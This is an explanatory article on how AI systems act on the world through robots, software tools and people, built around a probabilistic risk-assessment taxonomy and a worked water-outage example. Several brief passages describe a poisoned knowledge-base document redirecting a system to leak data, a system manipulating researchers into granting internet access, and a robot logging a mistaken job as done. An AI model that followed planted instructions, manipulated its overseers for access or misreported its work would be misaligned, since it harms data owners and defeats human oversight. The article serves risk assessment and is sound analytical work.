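# How AI systems affect the world through machines, software and people

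## What it means for an AI system to act on the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system outputs text, numbers or electrical signals. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is and picks one. An image classifier returns a label and a score. A robot's control model returns target positions for the robot's joints. None of these outputs changes anything outside the computer until a motor draws current according to the numbers, a program runs the text as a command, or a person reads the text and acts on it.

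*Actuation* is turning an output into a change outside the system, and an *effector* is whatever makes the change. Effectors matter in assessing risk because the same output can be harmless or disastrous depending on what receives it. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) point out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that once a model can modify files, run code or operate a desktop, its hallucinations (fluent outputs with no basis in fact) can become concrete failures instead of incorrect text. A wrong file name that would waste a minute of the reader's time in a chat window may destroy somebody's work in a deletion command.

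### Sensors, effectors and the loop between them

In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that ...". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare this with six later definitions from computer science and find that all of them require an agent to be able to interact with an environment and influence it. The 1995 definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which has a thermometer for a sensor and a switch for an effector. It doesn't require intelligence or understanding, which makes it useful for discussing harm, since a system can do damage without either.

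The definition also leaves open what an effector can be. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) lists interfaces that can receive a system's outputs, including robotic actuators, code interpreters, games, other language models, and monitors "and the people looking at them". In its taxonomy of the tools that AI agents use, the US standards agency NIST includes a similar range under "action", with robotic arms, laboratory tools, code execution, website interaction and phone calls to humans. Unlike a robotic arm, a person can refuse, and this difference is a large part of what distinguishes one kind of action from another.

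Sensing and acting form a loop, which Arunkumar and colleagues describe as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under incomplete information. Suppose a language model has access to a shop's customer database and is instructed to correct an address. Step $t$ of the loop goes as follows.

1. **Observation.** The environment is in some state $S_t$. The system receives only part of it, $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$: one customer's record, say, and certainly not the customer's actual front door.
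2. **Memory.** The system updates its memory, $M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$, from the old memory, the new observation, the previous plan $Z_{t-1}$ and the feedback $E_{t-1}$ on the previous action.
3. **Plan.** The model, with parameters $\theta$, samples a plan, $Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$. Here the plan is to replace the street name in that record.
4. **Action.** It selects an action from the available tools, $A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$: an update command with the new street name in it.
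5. **Change and feedback.** The environment moves to a new state, $S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Env}(S_t, A_t)$, and returns feedback $E_t$, such as a message that one row has changed. The feedback enters the next round.

The effector has no symbol of its own in this scheme. It is part of the function $\mathrm{Env}$, which takes an action and returns a new state. Mathematically, that function could be a database server, a forklift or a department of forty people, but which one it is determines how long the action takes, how often the result differs from what the action specified, and whether anyone can undo it. The feedback can also be misleading. A database server reports that one row changed even if the row belonged to the wrong customer, so the error can persist through any number of turns of the loop.

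### Telling the three routes apart

The names of the three routes come from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), a framework for estimating AI risk with methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Its taxonomy of hazards lists *physical actuation*, *programmatic tool use* and *socio-cultural actuation* among the characteristics of a system that an assessor should examine, but does not define them. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a page on the PRA for AI website, repeats the list, also without definitions.

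The working definition here is based on the effector, which is whatever makes a change in the world. To apply it, we take a single step, identify what changed, and ask what made the change.

- If a machine made the change by moving or by applying force, heat or current, the step is physical actuation: a robot arm moves a crate.
- If a running program made it, the step is programmatic tool use: a database command runs and a record disappears.
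- If a person or a group made it in response to the output, the step is socio-cultural actuation: a reader acts on an e-mail.

The restriction to a single step is necessary because almost every output passes through software before it affects anything else. A controller program relays numbers to a robot arm, and a mail server carries an e-mail. If passing through software were enough to make an action programmatic, almost every action would be programmatic and the division would be useless. Naming the change first avoids this problem. When an e-mail delivers an invoice to an accounts department, the mail server is the effector for the message's arrival in the inbox, and the person who reads the message and pays the invoice is the effector for the payment. The e-mail involves two changes, each with its own effector, and such combinations are common. Similarly, when an output goes to a second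 AI model, software is the effector for the hand-over, and any change the second model's output then brings about has its own effector.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate this test with two AI financial advisers. One can only recommend trades, while the other executes market transactions worth millions of dollars. Both could use the same model and choose the same trade, but the first has to convince a client, while the second needs a trading system to accept its order.

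A weakness of the test is that its result depends on how finely one divides the steps. A clerk might approve four hundred of a model's payment recommendations a day and read perhaps ten of them. Strictly applied, the test makes the clerk the effector, since no payment goes out without the clerk's click. In practice the clerk behaves much like a relay, and an assessor who recorded "human decision" at that step would overrate the protection it gives.

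### Capability, affordance and action space

A language model can write a working command in SQL, the usual language for querying and changing databases, to delete every order older than five years. But the command won't delete any orders without a database connection and a password, which are not part of the model.

The skill at writing commands is a *capability*. The connection and the password are *affordances*, which Sharkey and colleagues define as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in their Loss of Control Playbook, which advises policymakers on preparing for AI systems that escape human control. They give the example of a system that is able to correspond by e-mail but cannot do so until somebody gives it the means to send and receive messages.

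Sharkey and colleagues go further and split capabilities into three kinds. *Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. *Reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain from its present position. In their example of a reachable capability, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a web browser to find a calculator and succeed. In the database case, deletion is only an absolute capability if the model has no password and no way to get it. Once the model has the password, deletion is a contextual capability. If the password is in a configuration file that the model can open, deletion is reachable even before the model opens the file, and even if the people who set up the system believed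 otherwise.

This last possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on withholding access. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system that can contact the outside world only through a terminal researchers use to talk to it. If its absolute capabilities are great enough, it may manipulate those researchers into granting it internet access. Similarly, an employee might give a system the database password when it asks. A list of the affordances a system has today is therefore a poor guide to the ones it could get, and the difference between the two grows as models improve.

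Giving a system new affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities, which change through training. A developer can make a system considerably more dangerous without changing the model, just by connecting it to something else. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever anyone proposes to expand a system's affordances, as well as when a new model comes out.

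An *action space* is the set of actions a system can take with the tools and permissions it has. Suppose a model has the password to a read-only database account. It can run any query but can't delete anything. An account with full rights would also let it update and delete data, which would expand its action space without changing its skill. Stix and colleagues distinguish permissions from affordances to handle such cases. A system can't post on a social media site if it has access to the site but no permission to post, or permission to post but no access.

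Whether a restriction removes an action from an AI system's action space depends on what enforces it. If the database server refuses deletion commands from the system's account, deletion is outside the action space. Deletion is still inside it if the only obstacle is an instruction to delete nothing, because the restriction then relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions, which Sharkey and colleagues would class as a *propensity*.

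Papers define these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has, and "affordances" for the system's components and design. By that definition, the model without the password lacks the capability to delete orders, whereas by Sharkey and colleagues' definition it has the capability but lacks an affordance. Wisakanto and colleagues use "affordances" more broadly, for the inputs, configurations and surroundings that enable a system to function and interact with its environment. A statement such as "the model can delete customer records" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definitions the writer is using. Sharkey and colleagues' definitions are the most useful for studying effectors because they separate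 what the model has learned from what somebody has connected it to.

### Hazard, harm and pathway

A *hazard* is a source of potential harm, and *harm* is the damage itself. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, the hazard is a critical power grid failure caused by an AI system, and the harm is the widespread disruption from prolonged outages. A hazard can exist for years without causing any harm. A model that occasionally picks the wrong record becomes a hazard to the shop's customers as soon as it receives the password with full rights, even if its first thousand commands are all correct.

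Definitions of harm vary. The AI Standards Hub defines it broadly as damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with a person's fundamental rights, and expects the European standards supporting the EU's AI Act to adopt this definition. *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, while intangible harm either cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. A crushed hand is a tangible harm, but a change in what a community believes may be intangible, which makes it harder to count.

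A *hazard pathway* is the chain of causal steps from a property of the system to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues, who call it a risk pathway, give the example of a system that looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers. The system can take in documents from outside, so an attacker plants one with hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the knowledge base. Later, during a routine query, the system retrieves the planted text, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to someone who has no right to see them. The harm is a breach of confidentiality.

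In that chain the data leave through software, so the decisive step is programmatic tool use, which comes near the end. Most of the earlier steps concern how the bad instruction got in, and they would be much the same if the system had been driving a machine or drafting a letter. The effector determines what the instruction can then do. If a system with the same poisoned knowledge base had no means of sending anything, it could still mislead the person who asked the question, but it could not mail the data out by itself.

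### Five properties for comparison

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's causal power by how much it can change and by the kind of environment it operates in, and they suggest speed, scale and reversibility as further dimensions. These three are useful for comparing how AI systems act through machines, software and people. It also helps to compare how visible an action is and which people or systems it depends on to work.

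*Speed* is the time between an output and the change it leads to. A database server may take milliseconds, a robot arm takes as long as its motors need to move it, and an e-mail takes effect when somebody opens it. For safety, this interval matters relative to the time a supervisor needs to notice a mistake and stop it.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and how much effort or money that would take. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast simulated environments, which people can often reset, with physical ones, where changes persist and may be permanent. Software lies somewhere between, depending on factors such as whether there is a recent backup.

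*Scale* means how much a single output can change and how easily the action can be repeated. Repetition is easy to underrate. Wisakanto and colleagues note that some harms do not show up in accuracy tests and emerge only from correlated decisions across many users or copies of a system.

*Visibility* covers whether people notice the change and whether they can trace it to the system. Stix and colleagues observe that a system with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its user's knowledge. A slow loss of trust in institutions, a case from Wisakanto and colleagues, may be hard to detect because it doesn't happen at a single moment.

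The remaining property is *what must cooperate* for an action to succeed. The robot arm needs power, working joints and a crate roughly where the model's output places it. The database command needs a valid password and a server that accepts it. The e-mail needs a reader who opens it, believes it and has the authority to act on it. An action can fail at any of these points, and someone can also deliberately stop it there. Sharkey and colleagues propose guardrails that require a system to ask for human permission before it goes online, spends money, starts new copies of itself or runs code. This would make a person's cooperation necessary for actions that otherwise need only a machine's.

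## How a hazard taxonomy from probabilistic risk assessment classes the three routes

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how likely a complex system is to cause an accident and how bad the accident would be. They split each possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each step. PRA suits industries where the worst accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them.

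Wisakanto and colleagues had to change the method to apply it to AI. A conventional assessment starts from failures that engineers already understand. They know, for example, that a rocket may explode and roughly how far the damage can reach. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable list of parts and ways for them to break, so assessors must search for hazards before they can estimate anything. They use the taxonomy that contains the three routes to do this. It is designed for breadth over precision, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

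### Four categories and five levels

The taxonomy has four top-level categories. Capability, domain knowledge and affordance describe where a harm can start, and impact domain describes where it ends up.

| Category | What it covers | Groups | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ability to perform tasks, from recognising patterns to complex planning | 5 | 32 |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity | 1 | 5 |
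| Affordance | Inputs, configurations and surroundings that let the system function and interact with its environment | 1 | 6 |
| Impact domain | Parts of life where harm occurs, from human bodies to ecosystems | 3 | 18 |

The taxonomy has five levels, running from categories through groups, aspects and clusters of hazards to single hazards. For example, an AI-induced failure of the power grid is a single hazard under the aspect Societal Infrastructure & Institutions, which belongs to the group Societal in the category impact domain. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to add their own clusters and hazards, using sources such as incident databases and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that computer attackers use.

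The three routes are aspects, the middle level of the taxonomy, in a capability group called Environment Interaction. This group has five members: World Accessibility, Physical Actuation, Sensor Understanding, Programmatic Tool Use and Socio-cultural Actuation. The other capability groups are Reasoning, Agency, General Knowledge Structure and Richness of Engagement. The taxonomy therefore treats moving a robot arm as an ability of the system, just as it treats deductive reasoning.

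### Is acting on the world a capability?

This placement is debatable, because the affordance category contains an aspect called Tool Accessibility, alongside Access Control, Resource Access and three others. The taxonomy page on the PRA for AI website describes affordances as "How the AI interacts with its environment", which is nearly the name of the capability group. An assessor with only these labels could reasonably put a robot arm in either the affordance category or the capability group.

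One way to test whether a route is a capability is to remove the equipment and see what the model can still do. A model that loses its login to a waterworks can still write commands for the control software, just as a model without a database password can still write queries, so classing Programmatic Tool Use as a capability makes sense. Physical Actuation also passes, because a control model learns to turn valve handles in training, while an engineer adds the arm separately.

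Socio-cultural Actuation fits the taxonomy less neatly. Skill at persuasion is a capability, but a persuasive system also needs an audience to have any effect, and the taxonomy has no obvious affordance for that. Speed & Scale could cover how many people a system talks to, but not who they are. One conversation with the night operator of a waterworks may matter more than ten thousand with people who have no access to the valves.

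World Accessibility is the most problematic aspect. Its name suggests that the system can reach the world, which surely depends on its connections. The paper lists it without defining it, so assessors must decide for themselves how it differs from Tool Accessibility, and they may well disagree.

Wisakanto and colleagues let the categories overlap on purpose, because strict boundaries would leave gaps and because overlap helps assessors notice interactions.

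This defence is reasonable for a search tool, since finding the same hazard twice takes an assessor a few extra minutes and missing it could be far worse. The overlap also doesn't inflate the headline score, because the framework's report card uses the highest risk level among the scenarios in a group rather than their sum.

This overlap causes more trouble when assessors need to vary one aspect while holding the others fixed, as one of the framework's main techniques requires. If Programmatic Tool Use includes having the tools, assessors can't raise it to its maximum while leaving Tool Accessibility unchanged.

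### Influencing people and reading them

Socio-cultural Actuation is closely related to Psychosocial Navigation, which belongs to a different capability group, Richness of Engagement, that also includes Multilinguality and Cognitive Offloading. The names suggest that navigation means handling a social situation, while actuation means changing something through it. For example, a companion chatbot navigates when it notices a user's distress and adjusts its tone. If a system's message leads two hundred people to boil their tap water, that is actuation, even if the system sent everyone the same sentence and could not detect how they felt.

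On this reading, Psychosocial Navigation supplies the information that makes Socio-cultural Actuation effective, roughly as Sensor Understanding does for Physical Actuation. But only Sensor Understanding is in the same group as the action it supports. An assessor who works through Environment Interaction alone would consider whether a robot interprets its sensor data well, but might never consider whether a chatbot understands people well.

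Hazards that involve people can easily end up under different headings, as the paper's own example of phishing shows. Spear-phishing is fraud that uses a message tailored to its victim, so it is plainly a case of acting through a person by the effector test. Wisakanto and colleagues put it under domain knowledge, as a matter of psychology and cognitive science. That is defensible because the attack depends on such knowledge, but anyone who counted only the entries under Socio-cultural Actuation would underestimate how much risk comes through people.

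### Searching for hazards one aspect at a time

In *bottleneck analysis*, assessors work out what new harms would become possible if one aspect of a system reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. They look for thresholds at which a new harm becomes possible. For example, a maintenance robot at a waterworks may have a grip too weak for the largest valves. Improving its grip changes little until it can turn the valve on the main pipe. It can then cut off a town's water, even though its judgement is no worse than before.

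They can apply the same technique to an impact domain by holding the AI system fixed and making its surroundings more fragile. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of collective epistemics, the ways a society establishes what is true. If these weaken even moderately, existing systems may be able to do damage they couldn't do before. In the waterworks example, the town might close its spare reservoir. The robot would be no stronger or more prone to error than before, but the town would have no reserve supply to rely on when it made a mistake.

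Holding everything else fixed is artificial, because a new model usually improves at planning, programming and conversation together. To compensate, assessors who choose a more thorough protocol also examine how pairs of aspects combine. Two aspects may open a pathway that neither opens alone, make an existing risk larger, or change its character. The taxonomy's 10 groups form 45 pairs, but its 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 triples, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend looking for triples among known and imagined threats instead of checking them all. In their example, logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system would together let an AI system plan an attack that it could not plan without all three.

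Assessors also consider two kinds of hazard for each aspect. A *competence-based hazard* is harm from a system succeeding at something people don't want, and an *incompetence-based hazard* is harm from a system failing at something they do want. If an attacker instructs a software agent to cut off a town's water and it does so, the hazard is competence-based. If the agent cuts off the water by accident while trying to save electricity, the hazard is incompetence-based, even though it might send the same command.

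The distinction matters in practice because ordinary tests are much better at finding incompetence than harmful competence. A developer can measure accuracy against known right answers, but there is no list of all the harmful things a system might do well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms, so if they are right, existing tests are worst at finding the most harmful hazards. They acknowledge the objection that every failure could be described as a fault in how somebody specified the task, since a system that efficiently does the wrong thing has failed to do the right one. They keep the distinction as an aid to finding hazards, which doesn't require it to be exact. Many of the worst cases combine both kinds of hazard, such as a system that plans well but understands the side effects of its plans badly.

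### One dry town, three pathways

Traditional assessments often begin with an initiating event, such as the failure of a component. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives several equivalents for AI, including a hallucination, a sudden jump in capabilities, and a hostile user who gets past a model's safeguards. To trace what could follow, assessors describe a risk pathway with six elements:

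1. The *source aspect* is the capability, knowledge or affordance that could start the pathway.
2. The *source aspect-adjacent hazard* is the danger that arises directly from it.
3. *Intermediate steps* are the states through which the risk passes.
4. *Propagation operators* are the mechanisms that carry the risk from step to step, and sometimes enlarge or transform it.
5. The *terminal aspect-adjacent hazard* is the vulnerability or failure through which the risk reaches society.
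6. The *terminal aspect* is the impact domain where the harm occurs.

Suppose a town gets all its water from one treatment works, which pumps it to a hilltop reservoir that holds an eight-hour supply. An AI system helps to run the works, and one morning the taps are dry.

In one version, the source aspect is Physical Actuation. A maintenance robot can turn any valve in the works, and the adjacent hazard is that it may turn the wrong one. Staff send it to close the drain on a filter, but it misreads a corroded tag, closes the pipe to the reservoir and logs the job as done. The reservoir begins to empty. The propagation operators are *malfunction*, which is harm from an error in normal operation, and *compounding*, which is harm that appears only when something else also goes wrong. In this case, the low-level alarm is out for repair. The terminal hazard is the failure of the town's water supply,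 and the terminal aspect is Societal Infrastructure & Institutions. The harm is that a hospital, several thousand homes and every fire hydrant lose water.

A software agent could empty the same reservoir through Programmatic Tool Use. The agent saves electricity by adjusting setpoints, the target values that automatic controllers hold machinery to. The adjacent hazard is that the controllers accept any number in the right format. The agent requests a pressure of 0.5 bar instead of 5, and the pumps slow until almost nothing reaches the reservoir. The works has three pumps so that two can cover if one fails, but the agent sends all three the same number. The operator is *correlation*, in which harm comes from the same decision made many times. The pathway ends in the same failed supply and the same terminal aspect. It starts with the agent's skill with software, although a later step, the slowing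 of the pumps, is physical.

In the third version, the assistant has no robot or login and only answers the night operator's questions, so its source aspect is Socio-cultural Actuation. The adjacent hazard is that the operator may act on a confident answer without checking it. When a faulty sensor shows a strange chlorine reading, the operator asks what it means. The assistant replies that contamination is likely and argues for closing the works at once, and the operator closes it. The laboratory needs twelve hours to show that the water is safe, but the reservoir lasts only eight, so the supply fails. One propagation operator is a *psychological effect*, the assistant's influence on the operator's thinking. Another is *entrainment*, a system's tendency to draw people into persistent use. After months of good advice, the staff have stopped looking things up. The harm again falls on Societal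 Infrastructure & Institutions.

This pathway combines competence with incompetence, because the assistant was good at persuading but bad at diagnosing. If the water had really been contaminated, the same words might have saved lives.

Because the three pathways share their last two elements, what assessors find depends on where they start. Forward chaining starts from a source aspect, so assessors who begin with the robot reach the dry taps without finding the assistant. Backward chaining starts from the dry taps and looks for everything that could cause them, so it has a chance of finding all three pathways. The shared elements also matter for prevention. A padlock on the valve stops only the robot, a limit on permitted setpoints stops only the agent, and a rule that two people must approve a shutdown stops only the hasty operator. A second reservoir would help with all three pathways and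 with any that nobody has thought of.

The propagation operators are the least settled part of the method. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 of them in seven categories, and the list mixes different kinds of thing. Correlation and compounding are mechanisms by which risks spread. Malfunction and targeted misuse read more like causes, while economic and environmental effects are close to being impact domains. Wisakanto and colleagues also use their terms inconsistently. They define *accumulation* as small harms adding up to a major one and *accrual* as an unlikely event becoming likely over time, but in an example about biased medical diagnoses they use "accrual" for small harms adding up. The operators are useful as prompts for assessors who might otherwise stop at the first technical failure, but they don't provide a way to calculate how much a risk grows between one step and the next. Wisakanto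 and colleagues say that for societal steps assessors will mostly rely on structured expert judgement.

### Scoring severity

Once assessors have a scenario, they rate its harm on a scale of six severity levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". The upper bound of level $n$, in deaths, comes from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers, the sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it:

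$$HSL(n) = \operatorname{Round}\left(\prod_{k=8}^{n+7} \operatorname{Fibonacci}(k)\right)$$

Level 1 ends at 21 deaths, the eighth Fibonacci number. Each later level ends at the previous level's upper bound multiplied by the next Fibonacci number, so level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714 and level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270. After rounding, each upper bound becomes the lower bound of the next level.

| Level | Upper bound before rounding (deaths) | Lower bound (deaths) | Lower bound (damage) | Damage per death |
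|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 714 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 39,270 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | 3,495,030 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 | 503,284,320 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6 | 117,265,246,560 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The bounds grow faster than exponentially because the multiplier increases at each level. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression to reflect how harms from AI can cascade through society. They picked the starting point to give practical bands, so the Fibonacci numbers are used for convenience rather than derived from evidence about accidents. The formula's upper bound for level 6 is about 117 billion deaths, many times the number of people alive, so that level effectively has no upper limit.

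The last column of the table divides the damage figure by the number of deaths, which gives $10 million per death at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5. At that rate level 4 should begin at $400 billion, so the printed figure of $40 billion appears to be missing a zero. Elsewhere the paper gives an example of a level 4 harm with losses of $500 billion, which also suggests a misprint. The difference could change a score, because a disaster costing $50 billion is "devastating" by the printed table but only "severe" by the corrected one. Level 6 also departs from the $10 million rate, but applying that rate would give $5 quadrillion, more than the total wealth of the world, so the lower figure is probably deliberate.

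### Scoring likelihood

To estimate likelihood, assessors break a scenario into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities together, each estimated given the steps before it. They can use test results as evidence. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor may use that figure to help estimate the probability of the corresponding step, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

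The following probabilities for the dry town are invented, but they show how the scoring works. Each row covers one year.

| Version | The system makes the mistake | The effector carries it out | Nobody corrects it in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Software agent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Assistant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Likelihood levels run from 0 to 8, and most span a factor of ten. All three products lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which is likelihood level 6. If the outage costs a few tens of millions of dollars, its severity is level 1, and the framework's matrix gives a risk level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. The agent and the robot get the same score even though the agent is three times as likely to leave the town without water.

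A longer assessment period can separate the three systems again. If the years are independent, the agent's probability over five years rises to $1 - (1 - 0.006)^5 \approx 0.030$, which moves it to likelihood level 7 and risk level 4. The robot and the assistant reach just under 0.01 and remain at risk level 3. The risk levels of two systems are therefore comparable only if both assessments cover the same period.

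The bands are deliberately coarse. Exact probabilities for events that have never happened would suggest knowledge that nobody has, and an estimate to the nearest factor of ten is often the most an assessor can defend. One awkward result is that, at severity level 1, probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in 2 produce the same risk level. Another is that likelihood level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million and level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion, which leaves a gap with no level. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which the paper cites as a model of rigour, is one in a billion per flight hour and falls in that gap.

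### How much the scores can support

The report card shows one risk level for each aspect group, taken from the group's worst scenario. Physical Actuation, Programmatic Tool Use and Socio-cultural Actuation are all in the Environment Interaction group, so they share one level. A warehouse robot and a persuasive chatbot could both score 6, and a manager who read only the card couldn't tell that they needed different safeguards, such as a fence around the robot and a second opinion on the chatbot's advice. An optional view sorts scenarios by the kind of societal damage instead, but all three versions of the dry town would come under critical infrastructure failure. Only the log of individual scenarios records the route. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a protocol that scores groups for standard assessments, but assessors can choose one that scores every aspect separately, which takes more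 work.

Assessors rely on expert judgement at almost every stage, including when they choose the scenarios, divide them into steps and estimate most of the probabilities. For unprecedented events, there is no record against which to check those estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that results may not be perfectly reproducible and that ready-made categories can discourage assessors from imagining anything outside them. Their main remedy is to make assessors write down their reasoning. Team members first estimate independently, then compare assumptions where they disagree and adopt the highest estimate that remains. This guards against complacency, but a larger team will tend to produce a higher score for the same system because it is more likely to include a pessimist.

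Much of the detail that would make estimates more consistent has been slow to appear. The paper gives a nine-step scale of competence for only one capability, World Model Richness, and examples of harm at each severity level for only one group, Reasoning. For the rest, it refers readers to a spreadsheet workbook that guides assessors through the process. PRA for AI planned to add hazard clusters to the workbook in June 2025, but in August its website still had the November 2024 version and listed the lower levels of the taxonomy as upcoming. In February 2026, the taxonomy page still listed examples of clusters and hazards as coming later.

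Two companion papers by Mallah, Wisakanto and Casheekar were meant to supply the theory, one on the taxonomy and one on the pathways by which AI could harm society. Neither seems to have been published. Until they are, assessors have well-chosen names for the three routes by which an AI system can act on the world, but must largely decide for themselves where each route begins and ends.

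## Physical actuation: robots, vehicles and machines

The robot that closed the wrong valve in the dry town went through several stages between receiving a picture of the valve and turning the handle. In a robot, perception software estimates what is in front of it, a planner chooses a movement, and a low-level controller sets how hard each motor pushes. Driverless cars go through similar stages to control their steering and brakes. The stages run at different speeds and use different information, so they can fail in different ways.

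### From a camera image to a motor

Many recent robots combine perception and planning in a *vision-language-action model*, a language model extended to take in images and output movements. *Action-aware Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2025) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model combines these image tokens with the tokens of an instruction, such as "put the pear in the bowl", and generates action tokens. A decoder converts the action tokens into a command for the robot's arm.

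The robot's picture of its surroundings is fairly coarse. In *D²-VLA* (2026), each image is 224 by 224 pixels, and the encoder divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 tokens. Three camera views make 768 tokens, and the instruction can add up to 200 more. A fingertip far from the camera may fill only part of one patch.

The usual command for a single arm consists of seven numbers, which *LaST₀* (2026) defines as follows:

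$$a_t = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \text{roll},\ \text{pitch},\ \text{yaw},\ g)$$

The first three numbers move the gripper in space, the next three set its rotation, and $g$ opens or closes it. Engineers call this a command with seven degrees of freedom, one for each number, though the arm may have a different number of joints. *StairVLA* (2026), for instance, sends seven numbers to an arm with six joints. The two-armed Unitree robot in *D²-VLA* needs sixteen numbers, fourteen for its arm joints and two for its grippers.

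Some models choose each number from a fixed set of options, much as a language model chooses a word. *Action-aware Dynamic Pruning* describes a version that divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins. Suppose the vertical shift $a$ can be anything from −5 to +5 centimetres. Each bin is then 0.39 millimetres wide, and the bin number is

$$b = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{a + 5}{10} \right\rfloor$$

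Lowering the gripper by 3 centimetres corresponds to bin 51, which the decoder turns back into −2.99 centimetres, a harmless rounding error. If the model outputs bin 5 instead, the gripper goes down almost 2 centimetres too far, perhaps into the table. Both outputs are single valid tokens, so a format check would pass either one.

The seven numbers give a target for the gripper, and the joints still have to get it there. In *StairVLA*, a calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that would put the gripper at the target. A low-level controller then drives each joint towards its angle, commonly with a rule like this one:

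$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $q^{*}$ the target, $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed and $\tau$ the torque the motor applies. The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how stiffly the joint pulls towards the target and how strongly it resists fast movement. Such controllers typically repeat the calculation hundreds of times a second or more, whereas the *StairVLA* arm took 8 or 20 commands a second from its model, depending on the task. The main reason for this split is to save computation. *CT-VAM* (2026) points out that running a full language-conditioned model inside the low-level loop takes a lot of it.

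None of the seven numbers is a force, and the model could output the same command whether or not a hand is in the gripper's way. If a hand blocks the gripper on its way down, the joints stop short of their targets, the difference $q^{*} - q$ stays large, and the controller keeps driving the arm downward. An arm that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, stopped 5 centimetres short, presses with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram load.

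The model may also take a while to respond to the hand. The *StairVLA* arm receives its actions in batches, carries out a whole batch in order, then waits for the next. A batch of ten actions at 8 per second would last 1.25 seconds, during which no new image would affect the movement.

### Robots and driverless cars in late 2026

Researchers still test many of these models on tabletops. The *StairVLA* experiments include tasks called Fruit25 and PushBlock, and before each trial the arm returns to a fixed position while the cameras warm up. These conditions suit comparisons between models, but they are much more orderly than a kitchen or a street.

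Driverless cars already operate on public roads on a large scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week. In California alone, the state regulator counted 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, which makes them no less dangerous to cyclists.

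These cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means that under certain conditions they do all the driving without human supervision. A person may help remotely, but nobody sits in the car ready to brake.

### What is different about machines

A new command cannot stop a moving machine instantly, because the brakes need time and distance to remove its kinetic energy. This energy, $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, grows with the square of the speed, so a two-tonne car has about 72 kilojoules at 19 mph and four times as much at 38 mph. A correct command can therefore arrive too late to be useful. At 25 mph a car travels more than a metre in 100 milliseconds, a delay that would probably not bother someone waiting for a chatbot's answer.

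A moving machine has no safe way to do nothing. An uncertain chatbot can decline to answer, but a car whose computer sends no command keeps rolling. If it brakes to a halt in a traffic lane, another vehicle may hit it. A walking robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone, and a robotic arm that lets go drops its load. Engineers have to choose a fallback for each machine in advance, and the right choice depends on circumstances that the machine may have misread.

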